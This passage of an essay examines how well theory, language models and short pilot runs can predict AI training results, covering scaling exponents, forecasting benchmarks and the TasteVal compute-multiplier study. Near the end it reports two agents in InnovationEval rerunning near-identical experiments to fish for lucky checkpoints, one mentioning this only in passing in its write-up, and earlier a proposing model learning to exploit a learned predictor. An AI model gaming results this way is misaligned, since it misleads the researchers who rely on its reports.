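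Plausible changes to both theories can accommodate the measured difference, but neither theory provides a way to calculate it for a new design. In the theory based on skills, suppose that the k-th skill takes k^s parameters, so that rarer skills take more. Learning n skills then takes about n^(1+s) parameters, and the exponent drops from α to α/(1 + s). Rare skills that depend on distant words may well take more parameters in an LSTM than in a Transformer, because an LSTM has to store everything it retains from earlier text in a fixed number of values. In the geometric theory, d describes the data as the trained network represents them, so a network that finds a simpler representation could have a larger exponent.

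Other experiments give mixed results on whether a model's design changes the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a study of machine translation in which the exponent for data was mostly stable across the designs tested. It also lists a study of models that predict forces between atoms, in which networks with built-in physical symmetries had different exponents from networks without them, on the same data and task. So design can change the exponent in at least some fields.

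### Predicting an exponent from text

The strongest advance prediction of a scaling exponent so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory needs two measurements of the training text, both of which they describe with power laws. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(-β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the number of known preceding tokens n increases, as n^(-γ).

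A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, chance correlations have a typical size of P^(-1/2). Setting this equal to n^(-β) gives the longest useful context, which is proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Putting that length into the formula for uncertainty gives

L(P) − E ∝ P^(-γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At those rates, halving the gap to the floor takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. Transformers that the team trained on different amounts of each text followed the predictions closely.

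The prediction depends partly on training, because the team estimated γ from the models they had trained on the most text. It also applies only when the amount of training text is the limiting factor, whereas developers are often limited by compute. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000.

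Cagnetta and colleagues suspect that many deep network designs share an exponent on the same text and differ only in the constant. They expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents because they learn too slowly from the available context. The LSTM and the Transformer could therefore have different exponents, but only if the LSTM is not one of the designs that share an exponent, which the team doesn't establish.

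### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore go further and argue that current language models share the same exponents even when their data differ. Their formula is

L = a/D^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + E

where D is the number of training tokens, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The first term comes from the way a model turns its outputs into probabilities, which makes learning slow down as its predictions become more confident. The second exists because a model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. The third falls with depth because the errors of different layers partly average out. New designs and better data change only a, b and c.

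With the best choice of D, m and ℓ, the gap to the floor falls as C^(-1/6). A change that makes the gap 5% smaller at one level of compute would then do so at every level, which is equivalent to having (1/0.95)^6, or about 1.36, times as much compute. If this theory is right, laboratories need far fewer large validation runs, because they can measure this constant gain with small ones.

So far the evidence for it mostly explains results after the fact. Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three existing families of models and left out some models that had too little training. They do predict that mixture-of-experts designs will keep the same exponents, but the earlier estimates count against this because they show the mixture-of-experts gain growing with compute.

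Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 for data is also about twice the values that Cagnetta and colleagues found. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its predictions over many words, and its exponent depends on the data. Later it becomes more confident, and the exponent approaches 1/3. If so, small or briefly trained models follow a different law from large ones, and a scaling ladder built from them would give the wrong exponent. Liu and Gore do not establish what determines which law applies, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on small runs.

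Researchers still disagree about what causes scaling laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws in networks trained on random walks through a graph, even though this data has no power-law correlations. Power laws in language may still explain the scaling of language models, but they can't be the only possible cause of scaling laws.

No theory of this kind appears to have predicted the result of a large run in 2026 before the result was known. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes the closest case. The team behind Marin, an open project that trains language models, published an expected loss of 2.252 before starting the run, and the model then reached a lower loss. The forecast came from a scaling law fitted to smaller runs, not from a theory of why loss falls.

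### Simulating a training run by thought

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues that an unlimited number of AI researchers could in principle replace experiments entirely. They could do a neural network's calculations in their heads and so learn the result of any training run without running it. Davidson credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt and uses it against economic models in which a fixed supply of chips caps progress however much labour there is, but accepts that it would not be feasible in practice.

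Simulating a training run by reasoning through each operation would take far more compute than the run itself, because AI researchers also run on chips. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. Even if it could simulate one operation of the training run with every token, simulating a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2 × 10^36 FLOP, as much as 200 billion runs of that size. Ten billion people who each did one operation per second would need about 30 million years to simulate the same run.

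Even a more efficient thinker that followed every step of a run would have to do at least as much arithmetic as the run itself. Reasoning saves compute only if it skips most of the steps and still gets the needed answer. For example, the total of a million random numbers, each either 1 or −1, will typically be about 1,000 away from zero. We can calculate this without adding the numbers, using only how the spread of the total grows as more numbers are added.

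μP is a shortcut of this kind. It ignores what the network learns and keeps only how the size of an update depends on width. Yang and colleagues point out that it is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a fairly small width, while the loss keeps improving. If the loss settled just as early, nobody would need the large model, and if the best settings settled as late as the loss, the small model would be useless for tuning. They call this a theoretical puzzle, and don't know where else to expect it.

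For a laboratory choosing between two recipes, the quantity worth keeping is the compute-equivalent gain, and sometimes only whether it is above 1.

### Which ideas theory covers

Theory is most useful when a laboratory scales up an existing design. Researchers can use it to predict many of the settings for a wider or deeper model, which removes most of the tuning at full size. This also helps when testing new ideas, because badly scaled settings can make a good idea seem less effective in larger models, as probably happened with Muon.

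Modest changes to the Transformer may give a nearly constant gain, since the modern and retro versions had similar exponents. Researchers still need small experiments to measure that gain. Theory helps much less with a design as different from the Transformer as the Transformer was from the LSTM, because nobody can yet calculate which designs will have a better exponent, and these are the designs a laboratory would most like to know about in advance.

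Theory can also suggest what shape of curve to fit, even when it can't predict the values of the curve's constants. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skills theory to derive a formula for training on limited text, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is. A lab that ignored this dependence could easily overestimate how much a larger model would gain from the same text.

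These theories of exponents mostly do not cover reinforcement learning. They describe networks that learn from a given set of data, whereas in reinforcement learning a model's own attempts determine what it learns from next.

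## Predicting results without running the experiment

Existing theory doesn't cover most of the ideas a laboratory considers, so researchers also rely on hunches formed by reading papers and watching earlier experiments. Since 2025, several teams have measured how accurate such hunches are, mostly testing language models and sometimes people. The easiest task is picking the better of two ideas, and predicting how much an idea will change a result is harder. But to skip a test, a laboratory needs a reliable estimate of the probability that the idea will work at the scale where it will be used.

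### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so their results were comparable. The winner was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. With a tool for searching older papers, the trained model picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for the model without this training using the same tool.

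The scoring was stricter than these percentages suggest. The team asked about every pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and gave credit only if the model chose the winner both times. Flipping a coin for each question would score 25%, while picking an idea at random and sticking with it would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model could also score 52% by answering consistently on 70% of pairs and getting about 74% of those right.

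New methods usually beat old ones in published papers, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. The team found that their model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. For 255 of the 289 shortcuts they tested, the trained model was right at least 62% of the time on pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

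To compare the model with people, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the most accurate researcher for each topic after seeing the results gives 27 correct pairs. The model clearly beat the majority vote, but it beat the best individuals by only two pairs. A researcher would also spend much longer than nine minutes with a summary before committing a large amount of compute. A later benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), compares AI systems with experts on the broader skill of research taste.

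The most realistic test used 35 unpublished ideas for better prompts, about half of them written by a language model. Researchers in an earlier project had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. Their model predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. Random guessing may also be too weak a comparison, because if most new ideas fail, always picking the baseline would beat it.

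Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same task with much smaller models. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and used 869 of them for testing. Under the same strict scoring, where random guessing gets 25%, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, which had no special training, got 61.1%. The trained Qwen model was right on 71% of pairs whose results differed by about one standard deviation and on about 85% of those that differed by two or three.

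This shows that a small model can learn which methods tend to win, but it is less clear whether it can forecast new research. The training and test ideas came from the same years and often from the same leaderboards, so the model could learn what had worked in that period. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it scored 46%. The best version, trained to reason before answering, scored 49%. The reasons it gave were often poor, and it sometimes favoured an idea for being "more recent" even though the descriptions contained no dates.

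### Agreement with experts

Some research has no measured results to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. A language model wrote proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

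The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. The team estimates that other researchers would do so 77% of the time, but this estimate often relied on comparing scores from different people, because no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both, that person agreed with the researcher 83% of the time. These figures describe clear cases. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

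Models also made avoidable mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

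Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting experimental results, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what experts prefer. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, experts did no better than chance at predicting results, so a model that copied expert opinion might not replace any experiments.

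### Predicting the size of an effect

A laboratory usually wants to know how much an idea will help, because a tiny gain may not be worth the effort. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading language models to predict a program's exact score after a proposed change. The programs came from eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and did tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes, and the team analysed the 269 that produced usable results. To get both good and bad outcomes, the team asked for changes that would improve the score in half of the cases and plausible changes that would worsen it in the other half.

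The predictors saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the edited code. To combine tasks scored in different ways, the team expressed each change in score in standard deviations (σ) of the real changes on that task. In the table, R² is the share of the variation explained by a straight-line fit between predicted and real changes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The slope is the average rise in the prediction for each 1σ increase in the real change.

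| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Average real change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, the best model had predicted about 1.2σ on average. But a laboratory has to estimate the real change from the prediction. The last column, R² divided by the slope, gives the average real change for each 1σ of predicted change. Ideas that Opus 5.5 predicted would gain 1σ gained only about 0.8σ on average, so scaling the predictions up to correct for the underestimation would make them less accurate.

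The 82% accuracy on direction should also be compared with a baseline of about 74%, which is how often the proposing models moved the score in the requested direction across all requests. A predictor could match that baseline just by recognising which ideas were meant to fail. In a real laboratory, somebody believes in every proposal, so the bad ideas are probably harder to spot.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for identifying abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Opus 5.5 predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would worsen the dog breed score by 1.29σ, but it improved the score by 1σ. The models' training data may also have included information about these competitions, in which case some predictions were partly memory. The team ran each idea only once, though, so random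 variation between training runs probably made the predictions look less accurate than they were.

Predictions of this quality are still useful for deciding what to try first. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if predictions and results are normally distributed, the idea predicted to be best in a large group will have, on average, a fraction √R² of the actual best idea's advantage over a typical idea. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is about 70%.

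### Past experiments and short pilot runs

Records of earlier experiments improve predictions more than extra thinking does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, which took about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from changes it hadn't seen, with and without earlier results in its prompt. They used Spearman correlation to measure how well it ranked the changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one.

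With records from the same setting, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, for each of five pretraining settings, the model was given records from only the other four, and the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model chose 3 of every 16 changes to run, the gain lost by missing the best change fell by 58% with records from the same setting and by 52% with records from other settings.

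In the setting with the most detailed comparison, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Among the 13 language models the team tried, the worst with records did better than the best without them. In these tests, then, AI researchers couldn't make up for missing data just by thinking longer. A company with a large archive of experiments, including failed ones, would have an advantage in deciding what to run.

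The records help less when the starting recipe differs. The optimizer Muon had helped in most of the other settings, but the standard recipe in the Nanochat setting already used it, and the Muon variant tested there made the trained model worse. A simple statistical method that averaged the results of similar changes predicted an improvement. The language model, without any records, correctly predicted a worse result because it had access to the recipe, which already included Muon's usual benefit.

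Short trials can also improve predictions. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier automated research, leaving out near-ties. A model had to choose the program in each pair that led to the better eventual result, either as written or after further edits. By reasoning alone, three leading models were right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, and combining their arguments raised this to 69%. When a model could run simplified versions of the programs for five minutes, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. It reached 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours.

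The first five minutes gained more than the next four hours. The models saved time by using less data or training for fewer rounds, but some shortcuts made the trials misleading. For example, accuracy fell when they removed the learning-rate schedule, because many of the full programs depended on it.

Foster and colleagues then used these predictions in an AI research agent that had 24 hours on one GPU for each task. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs and ran only the one the predictor ranked highest. The agent matched its usual 24-hour result in 14.9 hours with reasoning alone and in 15.5 hours with five-minute trials. Its average final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with reasoning and 0.729 with trials. Running every candidate and picking the best, without counting the extra time, would have given 0.748. So a predictor that is wrong about a third of the time can still save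 more than a third of the compute when the agent runs the top-ranked program and can recover from mistakes.

### When to skip a test

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a successful idea is worth G, adopting a failure costs L, and a decisive test costs t, all measured as percentages of the compute in a frontier run. If p is the probability that the idea works, the laboratory has three options:

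- Drop the idea, which is worth 0.
- Adopt it without a test, which is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average.
- Test it and adopt it only if it works, which is worth pG − t.

Testing is better than dropping the idea if pG > t, and better than adopting it untested if (1 − p)L > t. A test is therefore worth its cost when

t/G < p < 1 − t/L

With G = 20, L = 30 and t = 4, testing is the best choice when the chance of success is between 20% and about 87%. The laboratory should drop an idea with a 10% chance and adopt one with a 95% chance, without testing either. At 82%, testing is worth 12.4 and adopting the idea untested is worth 11.0, so testing is slightly better.

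The range narrows as tests get more expensive. At t = 12, both limits are 0.60 and no test is worth running, so the laboratory should adopt every idea with a better than 60% chance of working and drop the rest. At t = 1, the range is 0.05 to about 0.97, and almost every idea is worth testing. Predictions should therefore replace large validation runs well before they replace small runs, because even a good forecaster is rarely sure enough to skip a very cheap test.

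In practice, a small run uses little compute but is not conclusive, so a laboratory can use its result to update p and then apply the rule again to the larger run. If chips are scarce, t should also include the value of whatever else the laboratory could have done with the same compute. This raises t for every test and makes skipping some of them more attractive.

### Why accuracy is not a probability

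It is tempting to put a measured accuracy such as 82% into this rule as p. But accuracy is an average over many ideas, and the chance that a particular idea works also depends on how often ideas work in general. Suppose a predictor correctly classifies 82% of good ideas and 82% of bad ones. If half of all ideas are good, an idea that it recommends has an 82% chance of working. If only one in five is good, the chance is

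(0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.53

The laboratory should test such an idea. The predictor would have to classify about 96% of good ideas and about 96% of bad ideas correctly to raise the chance above 87%.

The same predictor is much more useful for rejecting ideas. When only one idea in five is good, an idea it rejects has about a 5% chance of working, below the 20% at which a test becomes worthwhile. If the laboratory tested only the 31% of ideas that the predictor recommends, it would lose 18% of the good ones. At the costs above, this approach is worth about 2 per idea considered, while testing every idea would only break even. Current predictors may already be good enough to save many tests in this way, but not to replace the final check on an idea that a laboratory wants to adopt.

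The ability to predict which of two ideas will work better is harder to use, because both could be worse than the current recipe. A laboratory would need to include that recipe as one of the options, as Wen and colleagues did in their test on unpublished ideas.

A predictor can also become less accurate once a laboratory uses it to choose ideas, because every predictor overrates some ideas and searching for the highest predictions tends to find them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained one language model to propose changes to training recipes and rewarded it based on the gains predicted by another language model. The predictor had the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

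Early in training, the predictor correctly ranked 72% of the pairs of proposals that the team checked with real runs. As the proposing model learned which proposals the predictor rated highly, accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance. In one case, the predictor overrated a harmful change to Nanochat's optimizer, and that change's share of the training proposals for Nanochat rose from 30% to 79%.

Lin and colleagues largely fixed this by occasionally running the proposals with the highest predictions and adding the real results to the predictor's prompt. Accuracy then stayed at 61% or higher. In one stretch of training, 69 new runs were enough to keep the predictor useful while it scored more than 14,000 proposals. Running the top-rated proposals also worked better than running the same number chosen at random, which makes sense because overestimating the top-rated ones does the most damage.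 A laboratory can therefore replace most of its tests with predictions, but it still has to run some, preferably on the ideas it expects to work best.

### Adopting several ideas at once

Frontier runs combine many changes, so small chances of failure add up. If ten independent changes each have an 82% chance of helping, the chance that all ten help is 0.82^10, or about 14%. For an 87% chance that all ten help, each would need about a 98.6% chance of helping.

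Whether this matters depends on how much damage a failed change does. Suppose that each good change makes training 5% more efficient and each bad one cancels one such gain. On average, about eight of the ten changes help and two do harm, and the bundle has only about a 0.4% chance of being worse than the old recipe. But if any failure can make training unstable and ruin the run, the relevant figure is the 14% chance that all ten changes work. A laboratory could reasonably adopt a bundle of small, low-risk changes based on predictions and save its tests for changes that might ruin the run.

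The calculation assumes that the predictions fail independently, which is doubtful if they all come from the same model. If all ten depend on the same belief about optimizers, then in the extreme case there is an 82% chance that they all succeed and an 18% chance that they all fail. Both outcomes are more likely than they would be if the predictions were independent. Interactions between changes, which experiments have found even in small models, make the combined effect even harder to predict. A single validation run of the whole bundle, like those Reflection AI made for Beam, deals with both problems.

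### Predicting from small models to the frontier

None of these studies tests whether people or language models can predict from small runs how an idea will perform at frontier scale. The leaderboard and conference studies compare published results without examining how those results change with model size. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes and note that their tasks are small machine learning problems, unlike training a large language model. Foster and colleagues predicted the results of programs that ran on a single GPU, and the benchmark by Baig and colleagues involves no experiments.

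The pretraining models used by Wang and colleagues had between 100 million and 190 million parameters. In one comparison, the records for predicting results in a 190-million-parameter model included results from a 100-million-parameter version of the same design. The larger model takes only about 3.6 times as much compute if both get the same number of tokens per parameter, while small runs and the frontier differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Even with this small difference, the records improved the ranking of changes, from a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78, but increased the average error in the predicted gains by about 8%.

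A proper test would start with about 100 ideas that a laboratory is considering, including some that did badly in small models. Leaving those out would hide the crossovers that worry people most. Researchers would run each idea at several small sizes, up to perhaps 10^19 FLOP, and give the results to experts and language models. These forecasters would record the probability that each idea helps at 10^22 FLOP and the gain they expect. The laboratory would then run all 100 ideas at that size, with separately tuned settings, regardless of the forecasts. This would take about a tenth as much compute as a frontier run, plus tuning and repeated runs, as would the earlier proposal to rerun a sample of rejected ideas.

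The laboratory should compare the forecasts with two simple baselines. One assumes that the gain stays the same as in the largest small run, and the other extends a fitted scaling law. If a language model can't beat these, its judgment adds nothing to the small runs. The laboratory should also repeat the test for a few ideas at 10^24 FLOP, because forecasts that are accurate over a thousandfold increase in compute may not be as accurate over a 100,000-fold increase.

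Companies could try a cheaper version with their own archives by hiding the results of old large runs and asking a model to predict them from the small ones. The main weakness is that the archives mostly contain large runs of ideas that had already looked good.

Testing forecasters on 100 ideas would be enough to compare them, but hardly enough to justify skipping validation runs. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 of the ideas at least a 95% chance of success, and all 20 succeed. The true success rate for such ideas could still plausibly be as low as 86%, which is just low enough to make a validation run worthwhile in the earlier example.

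## Research taste as a saving of compute

A good prediction can save a laboratory one run. Researchers can also save compute by using each result to choose the next run well, even without an unusual talent for prediction. Suppose a team wants the best learning rate for a small model and knows only that the loss has a single lowest point within a certain range. If it trains eight models at evenly spaced learning rates, it narrows the best value to about 22% of the range. If it waits for each result and always places the next run inside the interval that must still contain the lowest point, eight runs can narrow it to 3.4%. Getting that close with evenly spaced learning rates would take nearly 60 runs, ignoring noise.

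Researchers learn very little from a run whose result everyone can predict, so they have to think of experiments whose results are uncertain and would change what they do next.

Research taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments, and interpreting their results. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, calls the last two "tactical taste." It describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from less computation.

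### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, measures this multiplier. It has eight tasks, including choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one they had decided not to use. That task is to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The score is the average loss of a small model trained on the selection, with every language counted equally. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean going through the Zulu text between four and five times. A researcher has to find out whether that is too much repetition, and decide how much of the budget to use on finding out.

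Differences in coding skill could easily hide differences in taste, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but never writes or runs the code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on one H100 chip and reports the results. Two other models check that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and that the Coder doesn't offer research advice.

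Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time, but its thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. It sees each submission's score on a validation set, while the final result is the score on a hidden test set.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field and then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that matches the baseline is therefore probably better than a typical expert.

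Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, s:

compute multiplier = (expert's compute to reach s) / (model's compute to reach s)

Whichever attempt ended at s counts as having used its whole budget. In the paper's example, the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, and the expert took 40, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had ended lower, and the expert had reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. The averages over attempts and tasks are geometric, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

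This comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level. For example, a model that ends well above the expert gets credit only for how soon it passed the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, and convert the results into expert units using models close enough to both references. The leading models' multipliers depend partly on this conversion.

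### More compute saved than score gained

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task. The table shows some of the results. On the final-score scale, 0 is a naive submission and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
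| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best experts. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but excluding it for everyone gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to matter much either, since Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did all the work itself.

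The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change in pace.

The two trends can differ because progress on a task slows over time. Late in an attempt, a slightly better score takes many more hours, so a researcher who ends slightly ahead may have saved a lot of compute. Suppose the score grows as C^k, where C is the compute used. A researcher whose scores are p times as high at every level of compute then needs p^(1/k) times less compute to reach a given score. If k is 0.16, a score 14% higher is equivalent to using about 2.3 times the compute, which matches the results for Opus 5.5.

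A constant k would make both trends speed up together, though, and only the compute multiplier sped up. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose by 0.31 and the multiplier grew by a factor of 1.7. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8, the score also rose by 0.31, but the multiplier tripled. The likely reason is that the experts' curves are steep at first and much flatter later, so the same gain in score corresponds to a larger saving of compute as models approach the flat end.

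The three-month doubling describes a real saving of compute on these tasks, but it is weak evidence that the models' judgment suddenly began to improve faster. Now that the best models have passed the experts, the trend depends on the shape of Opus 5.0's curve and could easily change pace again.

### Where the savings come from

The savings came from reusing published methods rather than inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 final submissions, from 18 models, with the published literature. Most submissions from weak attempts only tuned an existing recipe. Most attempts with a multiplier above 0.5 combined several published methods in a way nobody had published. A few changed the structure of a published method, but none contained an invented one, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The experts didn't invent any methods either.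 Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modified methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worth trying.

Better prediction probably explains only part of the improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the scores. They divided each error by the average change between successive scores earlier in the attempt. Guessing that the score would stay the same as last time gave an average error of 0.608. Repeated runs showed that random variation would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error of about 0.41, roughly halfway between the two. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, while the multiplier doubles every three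 months, which suggests that models have mostly become better at choosing experiments and using the results.

Newer models also use more of their budget productively. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their score after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models often made little progress beyond their first working solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

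Extra thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that, after starting an experiment, could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run, and it searched the literature much more widely. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the usual version at maximum effort and cost 53% more. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.86 to 2.18, so this extra thinking may have had no effect.

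In the earlier tests on predicting the effects of training changes, more reasoning hardly improved the predictions. Reasoning may help more when a researcher can use it to design a better experiment or look up what others have tried.

Thinking takes compute too, but its cost doesn't have to grow with the size of the experiments. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, with $100 going to 40 hours on the H100 and $182 to the Researcher, the Coder and the models that assisted them. If the experiments had used 1,000 chips for the same 40 hours, they would have cost $100,000, and even a 10% saving would have justified several thousand dollars of extra thinking. Good judgment is therefore most valuable when runs are large, provided that it works at that scale.

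Models are still worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement is real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results vary between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping repeats saves compute on *TasteVal*, where the scores have little noise by design, but it would be a bad habit elsewhere. If a researcher tries 20 changes that do nothing, the best of them will look almost two standard deviations better than average.

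### When the answer is a new method

This weakness caused more trouble in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had not seen the SDPO paper.

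Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and leaving out changes that the task didn't cover. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

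Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Neither matched the paper's result. Fable 5.1 began implementing SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. This looks like poor judgment as well as poor execution, because a researcher who remembers that a method worked in a published paper should first suspect a mistake in their own implementation.

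These results don't contradict a compute multiplier of 2.3, because a multiplier describes only results that both researchers can reach. A model might reach every score that known methods allow in half the time an expert needs, but never find the new method that a higher score requires, so its multiplier for that higher score would be zero. More compute wouldn't necessarily help, and the agents in InnovationEval already had 75 times as much GPU time as a Researcher in *TasteVal*.

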